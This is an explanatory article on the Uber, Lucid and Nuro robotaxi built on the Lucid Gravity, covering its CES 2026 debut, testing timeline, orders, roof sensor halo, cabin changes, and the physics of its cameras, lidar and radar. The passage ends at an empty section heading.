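# The Uber, Lucid and Nuro robotaxi shown at CES 2026: hardware and cabin design

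## The car shown in Las Vegas and the companies behind it

The Uber, Lucid and Nuro robotaxi is a self-driving electric taxi. It is based on the Lucid Gravity, a three-row SUV that private buyers can also order. Nuro, a company in Mountain View, California, makes the self-driving system. Riders will be able to book the taxi only through Uber. On 5 January 2026, at the annual consumer-electronics fair CES in Las Vegas, the three companies showed the version they intend for paying riders and gave a first look at the cabin screens Uber designed for it.

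According to the joint press release that Lucid (2026) published that day, the car was on show in Nvidia's exhibit at the Fontainebleau hotel from Monday afternoon until Thursday 8 January. Nvidia, the chip maker, had a reason to host it because the robotaxi's computer uses Nvidia's DRIVE AGX Thor. The release lists cameras, lidar and radar around the body and in the halo, a low module above the roof. It also lists lights on the halo that show a rider's initials, touchscreens for the passengers, and room for up to six people. These details all come from the companies themselves. Reuters' *Lucid-Nuro-Uber Unveil Robotaxi for Production* (2026) discussed the three companies alongside Tesla and Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, but its account of the road tests also came from the three companies.

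The companies call the robotaxi a Level 4 vehicle, on a scale published by the engineering body SAE International that runs from 0 (no automation) to 5 (a car that can drive itself anywhere). A Level 4 system does all the driving within set conditions, without needing a human to take over. Those conditions, called the operational design domain, are the roads, speeds, weather and places the system is designed for. If a sensor fails or fog rolls in, the vehicle has to reach a safe state, called the minimal risk condition, without help from a person in the front seat. This usually means stopping. Much of the hardware follows from this requirement. The Gravity sold to private buyers (the consumer Gravity, from here on) has a system called DreamDrive Pro, which EVMagz describes as Level 2. It helps with steering and speed while the driver watches the road and stays responsible throughout.

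Lidar measures distance with laser light, usually by sending out a short pulse and timing its reflection. Light travels about 30 centimetres in a billionth of a second, so if a pulse returns after 200 billionths of a second, it has travelled 60 metres in total and the object is 30 metres away. Repeating this measurement in many directions produces a three-dimensional map of points. Radar works similarly with radio waves, and it can also measure relative speed directly, because a moving object shifts the frequency of the echo. Radar produces a coarser picture than lidar but is less affected by rain and fog.

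### Who builds, who drives, who owns

Lucid, a carmaker headquartered in Newark, California, builds the vehicle at its factory in Casa Grande, Arizona. Under the plan Lucid (2025) and its partners announced on 17 July 2025, workers there will also fit the self-driving hardware on the assembly line. Nuro's software goes in later, when Uber commissions the vehicle.

The Nuro Driver is a package of software, sensors and computer that Nuro offers for other companies' vehicles. Nuro also leads the safety case, a documented, evidence-based argument that the robotaxi will operate safely. The evidence will come from simulation, closed-course driving and supervised driving on public roads. Uber designs what the rider sees and touches and pays for the fleet. According to Nuro's page on the programme, Uber has licensed the Nuro Driver and will own and operate the vehicles along with outside fleet companies.

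Waymo, Tesla and Amazon's Zoox offer rides through their own apps, as Kothari notes in *Lucid Gravity Robotaxis Just Took A Major Step Toward Commercial Launch*. Uber has no driving system or car factory of its own in this programme and relies on its partners for both. The slogan "Built by Lucid, Driven by Nuro" suggests a cleaner split between those partners than there is, because Lucid's steering, motors and brakes carry out the commands from Nuro's computer. In *Robotaxi Readiness* (2026), a post about steering, acceleration and braking, Lucid wrote that its role "extends beyond simply supplying" the vehicles.

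The three companies also have financial ties. Uber invested $300 million in Lucid in 2025 and committed another $200 million in April 2026. Electrek (2026), citing a filing with the US securities regulator, put the resulting stake at 11.5% of the company. The July 2025 announcement also promised a multi-hundred-million-dollar investment in Nuro. Uber's chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, says that Lucid and Nuro are "executing extremely well". The praise may be deserved, but it comes from a customer and investor rather than an outside observer.

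### Prototype, show car and factory car

Reports about "the Lucid robotaxi" can mean any of several vehicles, and a statement that holds for one often turns up attached to another.

The cars on public roads since 2025 are engineering prototypes, Gravitys that carry self-driving hardware for development work. Lucid built the early ones in Arizona and sent them to Nuro in California, where the sensors and other equipment were installed, according to Supercar Blondie's *Lucid's first ever Nuro-Uber robotaxi has rolled off the production line*. Lucid (2025) dates the first deliveries for this engineering fleet to September 2025. The July announcement had already described a Lucid-Nuro prototype driving itself around a closed circuit at Nuro's proving ground in Las Vegas, so CBT News' *Lucid delivers first Gravity robotaxi to Nuro for Uber fleet* is not quite right to present the September handover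 as the first Gravity robotaxi.

That fleet grew to about a hundred vehicles, and Lucid (2026) reported that it had delivered the last of them in February 2026. They are fairly easy to find in Silicon Valley. *Lucid-Nuro-Uber Engineering Vehicles in Mountain View* (Herger, 2026) includes a video of several of them, filmed on 9 October. A spokesperson told Insurance Journal (2025) that the ride-hailing vehicles will be separate from the test fleet, so none of these cars should carry the public if Uber keeps to that plan. The test miles can therefore provide evidence about Nuro's software and the general sensor design, but they would not reveal a fault introduced when the ride-hailing vehicles are assembled, such as a badly sealed sensor housing.

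The car at the Fontainebleau was a production-intent vehicle, built to the design planned for the factory but before final validation and series production. The January release made the start of production conditional on that validation. A month later, Lucid's *Compromise Nothing* (2026) still put the installation of sensors on the Arizona assembly line "later this year", so the show car seems to have received its equipment some other way. The car is good evidence for the shape of the halo and the layout of the cabin, but not for how the robotaxi behaves in traffic.

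The public will eventually ride in the factory-built car, which is the version outsiders know least about. Kothari reports that the cars in the latest tests have hardware and software upgrades over those in the previous phase, but doesn't say what the upgrades are or whether Lucid installed them on its production line. In late November, AiSeek's *Uber Begins Driverless Robotaxi Tests in Four Bay Area Cities* (2026) still listed fleet production as a future step, though it is a weak source because it summarizes other outlets' reporting.

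The July 2025 announcement cites the Gravity's 450-mile range, an estimate under the US Environmental Protection Agency's test, as a reason the robotaxi will spend less time charging, but that estimate is for the consumer Gravity. The robotaxi's range is probably shorter, because its roof module, extra sensors and powerful computer add weight or draw power, and the halo sits in the airflow. Kothari notes that Lucid has not said how much the added weight reduces range or what the robotaxi version costs.

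### From the agreement to an empty driver's seat

The testing has changed over time. In October 2025 people were driving the cars manually, a Nuro spokesperson told Insurance Journal. From December the Nuro Driver drove them on public roads, with a safety operator, a trained person in the driver's seat, ready to take over. Electrek's *Uber begins early test rides of Lucid Gravity robotaxis* describes the next step, in April 2026, as "public test rides", but only selected Uber employees could book them, through the ordinary Uber app, and the safety operator was still on board. *Uber, Nuro and Lucid Pull the Safety Driver* (Faisal, 2026) dates the state permit to May, but tests with nobody in the driver's seat began only six months later, in November.

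| Date | Step | In the driver's seat | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 July 2025 | Companies announce the agreement; one prototype already runs on a closed circuit | Not stated | Lucid |
| September 2025 | Lucid delivers the first engineering-fleet vehicles to Nuro | Not applicable | Lucid |
| December 2025 | Self-driving tests start on public roads | Safety operator | Lucid |
| 5 January 2026 | Production-intent vehicle appears at CES | Not applicable | Lucid |
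| April 2026 | Uber employees begin test rides | Safety operator | Electrek |
| May 2026 | California grants Nuro a driverless testing permit for the Gravity | Not applicable | Faisal |
| 24 November 2026 | Companies announce driverless tests in Palo Alto, Mountain View, Los Altos and Sunnyvale | Nobody | Kothari |
| First quarter of 2027 | Planned public launch in the San Francisco Bay Area | Nobody | Kothari |

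The May permit came from California's Department of Motor Vehicles, which decides who may test self-driving cars on the state's roads. Faisal counts Nuro among only six companies allowed to test there without a driver. The California Public Utilities Commission regulates passenger service, and S&P Global's *Nuro secures CPUC permit to advance robo-taxi testing in California* reports that Nuro obtained a "Drivered Pilot Permit" from it. As the names suggest, the first permit covers tests and the second covers pilot rides with a driver on board, and neither permits a paid driverless service.

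According to Faisal, before Nuro tested the car on public roads with no one in the driver's seat, it ran the car driverless on its closed course in Las Vegas, where it staged encounters with pedestrians and with road users who ignored the right of way. It also ran large-scale simulations. Faisal adds that the supervised tests had been running around the clock in the Bay Area and Houston. The four cities of the November phase form a compact, mostly suburban stretch of Silicon Valley around Nuro's home town. San Francisco is not among them, although the companies say that more Bay Area cities will follow in 2027.

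The launch date has slipped. Under the July 2025 agreement, the first service was to open in a major US city in late 2026. At CES, Lucid still gave 2026, now for the Bay Area, and it repeated that date in mid-April. According to GeekRadar's *Uber’s Lucid robotaxi starts testing with the driver’s seat empty* (2026), the November announcement moved the opening to the first quarter of 2027, with employees taking the first driverless rides before then. Kothari's article on the new date gives no reason for the change, and Nuro's programme page still gives late 2026. S&P Global's *Uber, Nuro, Lucid plan Houston robo-taxi rollout by 2027* has service in Houston, the planned second city, starting in mid-2027, but the report assumed a Bay Area opening in 2026, so the Houston date may also be outdated.

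### A bigger order with fewer Gravitys in it

In July 2025 Uber said it aimed to deploy 20,000 or more Lucid vehicles with the Nuro Driver over six years. Some sources still cite that figure, but Uber raised its commitment to at least 35,000 vehicles on 14 April 2026.

The growth is in a second type of robotaxi, which Lucid will derive from its future Midsize vehicle. Lucid's *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026), a filing with the US securities regulator and so a firmer source than a press release, states that Uber and its fleet operators agreed to buy at least 25,000 of these. Lucid aims to start building them in late 2028, and the purchases run for six years from then. The total of 35,000 covers both types, which leaves a minimum of 10,000 Gravitys. Electrek describes the 2025 commitment as 20,000 Gravity robotaxis. If that is right, the firm order for the vehicle shown in Las Vegas has halved,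 while the total has risen by three quarters. The filing supports this reading, since it refers to "offset provisions" in the 2025 contract that appear to let some of the Midsize vehicles count towards the earlier promise.

The new commitment also depends on Lucid continuing to build the ordinary Midsize model, meeting quality thresholds and delivering on time. Purchases outside the United States depend on local permits.

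Price is the most likely reason for the shift. According to EVMagz, Lucid's finance chief, Taoufiq Boussaid, conceded that the Gravity's cost makes it less suitable for large-scale robotaxi service over the long term. The consumer version starts at $81,750 before the cost of self-driving sensors. Lucid plans a starting price under $50,000 for the Midsize.

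## Converting a consumer Gravity into a robotaxi

Lucid justifies making a taxi out of such an expensive SUV partly by saying that it hardly needs converting. At an investor conference in December 2025, Lucid's finance chief, Taoufiq Boussaid, said the Gravity needed "minimal changes, minimal fitting", whereas with some existing robotaxis "you have to add a lot of sensors like lidar" (Kothari, 2025, *Why Uber Picked The Lucid Gravity As Its Next-Gen Robotaxi*). The comparison is odd, because the Gravity also gets lidar from Nuro, along with radar and cameras.

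Boussaid's claims about the underlying car were better supported. The Gravity already had duplicate steering and braking systems, which can be expensive to add later, and Lucid hasn't changed the body structure or frame. But in May 2026 Lucid wrote that it was working with Nuro to engineer steering, braking and acceleration "from the ground up", so much of the engineering work seems to be in places a rider can't see.

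### The car Lucid starts from

The consumer Gravity is 5,034 mm long, 1,656 mm high and 1,999 mm wide, or 2,215 mm with its mirrors, according to *Lucid Gravity Grand Touring specifications* from the electric car database EVKX. Its wheelbase, the distance between the front and rear axles, is 3,035 mm. Kelley Blue Book, a US car-pricing guide, lists the same length, wheelbase and width with mirrors.

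EVKX lists the turning circle as 11.7 metres, while Kelley Blue Book lists it as 42 feet, or 12.8 metres. Different equipment or a different way of measuring could explain the gap, which matters a little for a taxi that has to turn round in a narrow street after a drop-off. It is unclear which Gravity version Lucid converts, but the 450-mile range the companies advertise matches EVKX's figure for the Grand Touring.

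The consumer car weighs 2,678 kg empty, and its maximum permitted weight is 3,280 kg. The 602 kg difference has to cover passengers, luggage and any added equipment. For example, six 75 kg riders, each with a 20 kg suitcase, would use 570 kg, leaving 32 kg for the halo, the other sensors, the computer and its cooling. The equipment may well weigh more, in which case Lucid would have to certify the robotaxi for a higher total weight, save weight elsewhere or limit the load.

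### The halo and the body panels

The halo attaches to the mounts that hold a roof rack on the consumer car. Lucid says it did not have to redesign the body structure for this. In the Verge article *Check out the halo on this robotaxi from Uber and Lucid*, Hawkins (2026) describes the halo as floating a couple of inches above the roof, whereas Waymo's sensor array sits flush against the car's roof. The Gravity has a glass roof, so using the rack mounts probably also spares Lucid from cutting or replacing the glass. Lucid hasn't described how the power and data cables get from the halo into the car or how it keeps water out where they enter.

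EVKX lists a roof cargo limit of 75 kg for the consumer car. Lucid could test and approve a permanent module separately, but the limit gives a rough idea of what the mounts can bear. Weight on the roof also raises the centre of gravity, which makes a car lean more in corners. If the halo weighed 50 kg and sat 1.1 metres above the centre of gravity of the 2,678 kg car, it would raise the car's centre of gravity by about 2 cm (50 × 1.1 ÷ 2,728 metres), a small change for a car with a heavy battery under its floor.

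Stiffness probably matters more, because a lidar's measurements are accurate only if its exact orientation is known. If the halo tilts forward by half a degree, the measured height of an object 60 metres ahead will be off by about half a metre, unless the software detects and corrects the tilt. The mounts therefore have to hold their alignment through potholes, car washes and years of summer heat. Lucid says it puts every system through closed-course driving and extreme-temperature durability cycles before deployment, but it has not published results for the mounts.

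The remaining sensors sit lower down, in the rear spoiler and the fenders (the panels around the wheels). Hardeep Singh, the chief engineer for Lucid's ride-hailing vehicles, agreed with Nuro's team that every sensor outside the halo should look like part of the original design, so Lucid matches the colour of the sensor housings to the bodywork.

This placement makes the car tidier than many test vehicles. Cameras and lidar need a clear window, but radar can work through a painted plastic panel if the paint doesn't contain too much metal. However, fenders are among the first parts of a car to get scraped in a tight street. A scrape that may be cosmetic on a consumer Gravity could move a sensor on the robotaxi, and Uber or its fleet partner would then have to take the car out of service to check the alignment.

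The halo probably raises the car's drag coefficient, a measure of how easily its shape moves through air, above the consumer Gravity's low 0.24. The effect on range depends on how fast the car drives, because air resistance grows with the square of speed. California's permit lets Nuro run driverless tests at up to 45 mph, according to Electrek, and air resistance at that speed is about half what it is at 65 mph.

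In slow city traffic, the computer's constant power draw could reduce range more than the halo does. If the self-driving equipment draws one kilowatt and the car averages 15 mph, each mile takes an extra 0.067 kilowatt-hours, on top of the roughly 0.27 that the consumer car uses by EVKX's figures. A 450-mile range would shrink to about 360 miles. The real power draw is undisclosed, so this estimate shows only that the loss could be large enough to affect how often the car has to charge.

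### A tougher cabin that keeps its steering wheel

Lucid names three changes inside the car: fixed cup-holder trays, secured armrests and a simpler centre console. It says it made them to toughen the cabin for thousands of rides, not to cut costs. Singh says limiting downtime is critical for a fleet, so the team wanted fewer parts that could fail.

A calculation with invented numbers supports Singh and shows why a part that is good enough for a private buyer can be a nuisance in a taxi. If a hinge has a 1 in 10,000 chance of breaking on any trip, a family that makes 1,000 trips a year has about a 10% chance of breaking it within the year. A robotaxi that gives 20 rides a day for 300 days makes 6,000 trips, which raises the chance to about 45%. The owner of a hundred such cars would replace that hinge roughly once a week.

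Lucid doesn't specify which parts of the console it removed. An obvious candidate is the mechanism that tilts the consumer car's lower touchscreen to reveal a storage space, since riders could break it or leave belongings behind it. The show car still had a central touchscreen, according to TechCrunch's *This is Uber’s new robotaxi from Lucid and Nuro* (2026). Lucid also says nothing about the upholstery, flooring or doors, which take heavy wear in any taxi.

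The conversion also adds parts that can break, including Uber's rear touchscreen and the lights and displays on the halo. The robotaxi may well have more points of failure than the consumer car, even if fewer of them are moving parts in the cabin. A broken touchscreen would be more serious than a broken armrest, because riders use the screen to contact support or ask the car to pull over.

The robotaxi keeps the Gravity's steering wheel and its 34-inch curved dashboard display, which now shows Uber's interface. City AM's *Uber’s robotaxi launch and the end of the chatty driver* describes Uber as "stripping away the steering wheel", which is wrong if meant literally. TechCrunch saw the show car in Las Vegas and described the display as sitting behind the steering wheel. Ten months later, Nuro released a photograph with its announcement of driverless tests, reproduced by GeekRadar, that shows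 the wheel still in place in front of an empty seat.

There are several practical reasons to keep the steering wheel, though Lucid gives none in its posts about the conversion. The tests in Houston still use safety operators, who need a wheel to take over, according to reporting that GeekRadar cites. Depot staff can use it to move a car whose self-driving system has failed. Lucid can also build robotaxis and consumer cars with the same dashboard and steering column. But a passenger might grab the wheel during a ride, and Lucid doesn't explain in those posts how the robotaxi would respond.

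The table below compares the two cars. The consumer car's dimensions, weights and range are EVKX's figures for the Grand Touring. "Confirmed" means at least one of the three companies has stated the point, which is weaker evidence than an independent measurement.

| Feature | Consumer Gravity | Robotaxi | Status of the robotaxi entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Body structure and frame | Standard | Unchanged | Confirmed by Lucid |
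| Length | 5,034 mm | No figure | Undisclosed |
| Width with mirrors | 2,215 mm | No figure | Undisclosed |
| Height | 1,656 mm | Taller because of the halo | Halo seen on the show car; height undisclosed |
| Empty weight | 2,678 kg | No figure | Undisclosed |
| Roof | Mounts for a rack, 75 kg limit | Halo on the same mounts | Mounting confirmed by Lucid; halo's weight undisclosed |
| Spoiler and fenders | Standard panels | Colour-matched sensors set into them | Confirmed by Lucid |
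| Cup holders, armrests and console | Standard | Fixed trays, secured armrests, simpler console | Confirmed by Lucid |
| 34-inch display | Lucid's interface | Uber's interface | Confirmed by Lucid; seen on the show car by TechCrunch |
| Steering wheel | Yes | Yes | Seen on the show car by TechCrunch |
| Uber touchscreen in the rear | No | Yes | Seen on the show car by TechCrunch |
| Driving system | DreamDrive Pro, Level 2 | Nuro Driver, Level 4 | Confirmed by the companies |
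| Range | 450 miles | No figure | Undisclosed |
| Starting price | $81,750, according to Kothari | No figure | Undisclosed |

### Fitting the hardware after assembly or on the line

Hawkins reports that Nuro's team fitted the self-driving hardware at Lucid's headquarters in Newark after the finished cars had left the Arizona factory, and that this process applies only to the engineering prototypes.

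Fitting equipment to a finished car usually means removing trim, running cables behind it, adding brackets and putting the trim back. This is slow, but it suits a small fleet whose design is still changing. Nuro's test cars received new hardware before the driverless tests in November 2026, so the design may have been changing until shortly before the planned start of production. It isn't clear whether those upgrades made the test cars match the factory version.

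On an assembly line, workers can lay the cables before trim covers them, and attach each sensor at the same station with the same tools on every car. The finished cars should then vary less, which helps Nuro because its software has to work on all of them. But a late change to a sensor may require new brackets, cables and instructions for the line, and an error in the procedure will recur in every car until somebody notices it.

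Reports from January 2026 conflict on whether the robotaxi equipment was already being fitted at the factory. TechCrunch wrote that it "is added to the Gravity as it's being built" in Casa Grande. Hawkins wrote that the work would eventually move to Lucid's assembly line. *Lucid, Nuro and Uber Unveil Autonomous Taxi* (Weber, 2026), a report for a manufacturing trade magazine, also describes factory assembly in the future tense.

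Lucid's February post, which still put the work later in the year, supports Hawkins. TechCrunch's present tense probably described the plan.

By April, production was expected to start in late 2026, according to The Next Web's *Uber and Nuro begin employee testing of a Lucid Gravity robotaxi* (2026), which cites a regulatory filing. The latest estimate, from AiSeek's summary of news reports in late November, agrees with the filing and says Lucid expected to start building the first vehicles for the commercial fleet "in the coming weeks". As of early December 2026, factory production appears to be close, but there is no good evidence that it has started.

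If the production line starts in December, the companies will have at most four months before the public launch they plan for the first quarter of 2027. In that time they must build the first cars, ship them to the Bay Area, load Nuro's software and check that the factory-fitted sensors perform as well as the ones Nuro's team installed. They could launch with only a few vehicles.

Lucid should have enough factory capacity to build the robotaxis, and weak demand gives it a strong reason to want the work. Dnistran (2026) reports in *Lucid Production Plunges As The EV Maker Tries To Clear Inventory* that Lucid cut one of the two assembly shifts at its Arizona plant in June and built only 2,954 vehicles in the third quarter, 38% fewer than in the second. Uber's minimum of 10,000 Gravitys, spread evenly over six years, comes to about 420 a quarter, or 14% of that reduced output.

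### How much factory fitting saves

TechCrunch wrote that installing the equipment during assembly saves the companies "some time and money" compared with Waymo's process of taking apart the I-Pace SUVs it receives from Jaguar and adding its own technology while putting them back together. The reasoning is sensible, since Lucid would avoid paying workers to dismantle newly built cars. But TechCrunch gives no figure for the saving and doesn't attribute the claim to anyone.

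Any saving from factory fitting also depends on volume, because preparing an assembly line costs money up front for tools, training and stations to check the sensors. If that preparation costs $20 million and saves $5,000 per car, to use made-up figures, Lucid breaks even after 4,000 cars. On these numbers, it was reasonable to retrofit a hundred prototypes and is reasonable to equip 10,000 robotaxis at the factory. If Uber took only 2,000 Gravitys, however, Lucid would have done better to keep fitting the equipment by hand.

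A fair comparison of Lucid's cost per car with Waymo's would cover everything from the arrival of the parts to the first paid ride. Labour hours at Casa Grande leave out the later work, when Uber commissions the vehicle and Nuro's software is installed. If technicians then spend a day realigning sensors that took minutes to attach, most of the advantage of quick installation disappears. The comparison should also include the share of cars that go back for repair in their first months. Neither Lucid's figures nor Waymo's are public.

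Waymo's Jaguars may soon be the wrong comparison. TechCrunch notes that Waymo plans to use more purpose-built vehicles, and those should need less dismantling. Once Lucid's production line is running, its robotaxis will have to compete with those vehicles on cost.

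## Seeing the road in every direction

Most of the hardware that distinguishes the robotaxi from the consumer Gravity detects what is around the car. Nuro advertises "360-degree awareness" from the cameras, lidar and radar. The car needs all three because each fails in conditions that at least one of the others can usually handle.

### What each sensor measures

Cameras record the brightness and colour of light from each direction. Lidar and radar don't record colour, so the car depends on its cameras to tell a red traffic light from a green one. Cameras don't measure distance, so software has to estimate it, for example from an object's apparent size or from how the picture changes as the car moves.

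*Nuro Driver's next-gen sensor architecture revealed* (Awan, 2025) gives the fullest public description of Nuro's cameras. It appeared three weeks before the companies announced the Gravity deal and covers Nuro's general sensor design, so the Gravity may differ in detail. The design has four kinds of camera: ultra-long-range, long-range, short-range and one for traffic lights. The ultra-long-range camera covers only 30 degrees from side to side, which concentrates its pixels on a narrow strip of road. Assuming its image is 3,840 pixels wide, a tyre 65 cm across, lying in the road 200 metres ahead, would span about 24 pixels. With a 120-degree lens on the same image sensor, the tyre would span only about 6.

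Darkness and glare are the main problems for cameras, which depend on outside light. Awan reports that Nuro's cameras record brightness with 24 bits, or nearly 17 million levels, compared with 256 per colour in an ordinary digital photo. That helps when low sun and deep shade appear in the same picture. The cameras also reduce the effect of LED flicker. Many LED lamps switch on and off too fast for people to notice, but a camera with a very short exposure can catch a traffic light while it is off and record it as dark.

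Lidar emits its own light, so it works as well at midnight as at noon. It also measures distance very precisely. To measure to within a centimetre, it has to time the returning pulse to within 67 trillionths of a second. Waymo's descriptions of its own lidar's precision differ slightly, though either level would be ample for driving. Waymo (2026) describes "centimeter-scale" accuracy in a February post on its newest hardware, while Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), from August, describes "millimeter precision".

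A lidar collects fewer points from an object the farther away it is. If neighbouring laser beams are a tenth of a degree apart, they land 9 cm apart on an object 50 metres away and 26 cm apart at 150 metres, where they might hit a pedestrian in only two columns of points. Major (2023), in *Rethinking the Role of Radars as Robotaxis Mature*, says that lidar loses the advantage of its dense points beyond 150 metres, while radar keeps its quality past 200. Major ran Motional, a robotaxi company part-owned by Aptiv, a car-parts supplier that makes radars. Waymo (2020) advertised a lidar that could measure objects more than 300 metres away. The two claims are compatible, because a lidar can detect a large object at 300 metres without collecting enough points to show what it is.

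Droplets in fog, rain and road spray weaken lidar by scattering its laser light. Some of that light returns early, as if from an object that isn't there. Very reflective road signs can also distort the three-dimensional picture around them. Waymo says in its February post that it redesigned its newest lidar to reduce both problems.

Radar works well in fog and darkness, but it measures only how fast something moves towards or away from the sensor, so an object moving straight across its view shows almost no speed. Its bigger weakness is that it measures direction coarsely. The smallest angle it can separate is roughly the wavelength divided by the width of the antenna. Car radars commonly use waves about 4 mm long, so an antenna 10 cm wide can separate objects about 2 degrees apart. At 100 metres that is nearly 4 metres, more than the width of a lane, so the radar could not reliably separate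 a car stopped in the robotaxi's lane from one stopped on the shoulder.

Radar is also prone to false alarms. In IEEE Spectrum, a truck company whose prototype had cameras and radar but no lidar gave the example of a manhole cover, which can appear much bigger on radar than it is.

Nuro's design uses imaging radars, which combine signals from many antennas to produce a sharper picture. Awan adds that additional radars measure elevation. Without that measurement, a radar can mistake a steel bridge over the road for a stopped lorry.

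### A lidar that doesn't spin

The traditional robotaxi lidar is a drum that spins several times a second, sweeping its lasers in a full circle. Nuro has replaced it with small solid-state units. Strictly speaking, a solid-state lidar has no moving parts. Some designs light up the whole scene in one flash, and others fire rows of tiny lasers in sequence.

Suppliers don't always use "solid-state" strictly, and some apply it to lidars with a small vibrating mirror. That may be why the lidar maker RoboSense calls one of its models "fully solid-state", as quoted in S&P Global AutoTechInsight's *RoboSense's advanced digital lidar selected for WeRide and Farizon's Robotaxi GXR*. Awan says Nuro's change leaves the system with "fewer moving parts", which is a slightly weaker claim than saying it has none. Nuro hasn't said which type it uses.

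Fewer moving parts should mean less wear, which matters in a taxi that works most of the day. Small, flat units are also easier to hide in a bumper or a slim roof module. But a solid-state lidar covers only the sector it faces. Three units with 120-degree views would cover the full circle with no overlap. Four would overlap by about 30 degrees at each join, so the software could check one unit's measurements against its neighbour's. These numbers are only illustrative, because the companies have not disclosed how many lidars the robotaxi has or their fields of view.

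If one of four fixed lidar units fails, the others still cover most of the circle around the car, whereas a car that relies on a single spinning lidar loses coverage in every direction if the motor seizes. But Nuro has to align every unit with all the others, and the halo holds several sensors, so a low branch or a car-park barrier could knock them all out of position together.

### The blind strip around the car

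A sensor on the roof can see over parked cars. A camera in the halo would see the head and shoulders of a 1.7-metre-tall pedestrian behind a parked saloon, while the saloon would block the view of a sensor in the fender. However, a roof sensor has a poor view of the ground beside the car because the roof itself gets in the way.

The size of the hidden strip follows from similar triangles. Put a sensor at height S, a distance a in from the edge of a roof of height R. The lowest line of sight that clears the edge drops by S − R over the distance a. It still has to drop by R to reach the ground, and at the same slope that takes a further distance of

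a × R ÷ (S − R).

The table below uses the consumer Gravity's height of 1.66 metres for R. The sensor heights and setbacks are assumptions, because the companies haven't published them. The last column gives the distance within which a child one metre tall is completely hidden, calculated as a × (R − 1) ÷ (S − R).

| Assumed sensor position | Height above roof | Setback from edge | Ground hidden beyond the edge | Child hidden beyond the edge |
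|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near the edge of the halo | 0.15 m | 0.10 m | 1.1 m | 0.4 m |
| Further in | 0.15 m | 0.50 m | 5.5 m | 2.2 m |
| Near the edge, but mounted lower | 0.05 m | 0.10 m | 3.3 m | 1.3 m |
| Middle of the roof, on a tall dome | 0.40 m | 0.70 m | 2.9 m | 1.2 m |

These distances start at the edge of the roof. The Gravity's sides bulge out further than that, so the car itself covers part of each strip. Straight ahead, the bonnet is more likely than the roof to block the view, so the calculation would need the bonnet's height and position instead.

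The results help explain the shape of the halo. A low module reduces air resistance and looks better, but a low sensor has to sit very close to the edge of the roof or it will miss a wide strip of ground. A spinning lidar in the middle of a module as low as the Gravity's would be close to useless for spotting a small child by the door. Small fixed sensors around the rim avoid most of this problem. Electrek's *Lucid, Uber, and Nuro unveil production-intent Gravity robotaxi with road testing underway* (2026) compares the halo to a cargo rack, and a module of that shape has places for sensors near the edge on all sides. The companies have not disclosed where the sensors sit inside it. They say only that they designed the module "to maximize visibility", in a summary published by ADAS & Autonomous Vehicle International.

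Waymo instead uses a central dome on the roof. As Hawkins noted, the dome sits flush against the roof but can still hold sensors higher than the halo does. Waymo also uses short-range lidars to measure distances close to the car, for example when the taxi passes cyclists or a parked car's opening door.

A well-placed sensor must also point far enough down to see the ground near the car. With the ten-centimetre setback in the first row, the line of sight to the nearest visible ground slopes down at 56 degrees. If a lidar in the same place had a lowest beam that sloped down at only 15 degrees, that beam would reach the ground almost 7 metres away. Long-range sensors usually aim close to the horizon to detect distant traffic, so the car needs other sensors to cover the ground nearby. Awan lists both long-range and short-range lidars in Nuro's design but doesn't give their positions.

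Lower sensors can fill in much of the hidden strip. Lucid puts them in the rear spoiler and the fenders. The spoiler is still fairly high, but it is at the very back of the car, so there is little bodywork behind it to block the view. Sensors in the front fenders also help at junctions. If a van is parked at the corner, the car has to creep forward until a sensor can see past it. A sensor 1.5 metres ahead of the halo gets that view with the car 1.5 metres further back.

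### When dirt covers the lens

Sensors near the wheels and the rear of the car collect the most dirt, and a robotaxi has no driver to wipe them. Lucid warns that dirt or glare can disable Drive Assist, which helps with steering and speed on the consumer Gravity. The car then alerts the driver to take control. A driverless taxi has to clean the sensor, keep driving using its other sensors, or stop.

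In a talk reported in Electrek's *Waymo CEO explains why Tesla’s camera-only self-driving falls short* (2026), Waymo's co-chief executive, Dmitri Dolgov, said a single leaf on a sensor can bring a robot to a halt. He also described a Waymo car that caught a tree branch its wipers couldn't shift and used its remaining sensors to drive itself back to the depot. In February, Waymo said its newest cameras have built-in cleaning systems for raindrops, grime and ice.

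Nuro has planned something similar. In 2024, when Nuro announced that it would license its system to other companies, Nvidia's *Ready to Roll* said that the next Nuro Driver would include systems for removing dirt from sensors. Neither Nuro nor Lucid has described the cleaning equipment on the Gravity, if it has any. It could use water jets, compressed air, wipers or heated covers. Water jets would need a tank that depot staff refill, and cleaning the halo's sensors with them would also require a hose up to the halo.

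The same Nvidia post mentions microphones for detecting sirens, while Awan refers to only "a microphone". One microphone can pick up a siren, but working out its direction takes at least two, because the software compares when the sound reaches each one. With microphones one metre apart, the arrival times differ by at most about three thousandths of a second. Waymo places several around its roof dome and says that its cars can often locate a siren before the emergency vehicle comes into view.

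### Turning three pictures into one

To combine the readings, the software needs each sensor's exact position and direction, and the exact time of each measurement. At 45 mph the car covers a metre in a twentieth of a second. If a camera image is that much older than the lidar scan, the software could place the same parked car in two spots a metre apart. An inertial measurement unit, which senses acceleration and rotation, lets the software correct for the car's own movement between readings. Awan says the one in Nuro's design meets the highest safety rating for automotive electronics. Nuro also claims that its software calibrates the sensors as the car drives. This could correct for a small tilt in the halo, though Nuro doesn't say how large an error it can fix.

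A simple way to combine two measurements is to average them and give the more reliable one more weight. Each weight is one divided by the square of the measurement's typical error. Say a camera puts a cyclist at 52 metres, with a typical error of 4 metres, while radar puts the cyclist at 48 metres, with a typical error of 1 metre. The camera's weight is 1/16 and the radar's is 1, so the combined distance is

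(52 × 1/16 + 48 × 1) ÷ (1/16 + 1) ≈ 48.2 metres.

The result is close to the radar's reading and slightly more accurate than either sensor's reading alone. For direction, the weights would reverse, because the camera measures it much more accurately. The method only works if the error figures are accurate. If mud covers half the lens and the software still weights the camera as if it were clean, the average gets worse.

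Modern systems mostly learn how to combine sensor data instead of following a fixed formula. The older approach produces a separate list of objects from each type of sensor and then matches the lists, which can discard useful information. A faint shape in a dark image and three lidar points at the same spot might each be too weak to count as a pedestrian, but together they should make the car slow down. A neural network that receives both before either is discarded can learn this. A slide in *ML at Waymo* (Tsui, 2026) shows Waymo using this approach, with camera, lidar and radar data all feeding one "sensor fusion encoder", a network that turns them into a shared description of the scene.

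Nuro's page describes an end-to-end AI model with separate safeguards, but not where the system combines the three kinds of data. Nuro also uses maps, which help the car work out where it is and what the road layout should be, but can't show a child who has just stepped into the road.

### Counting the sensors

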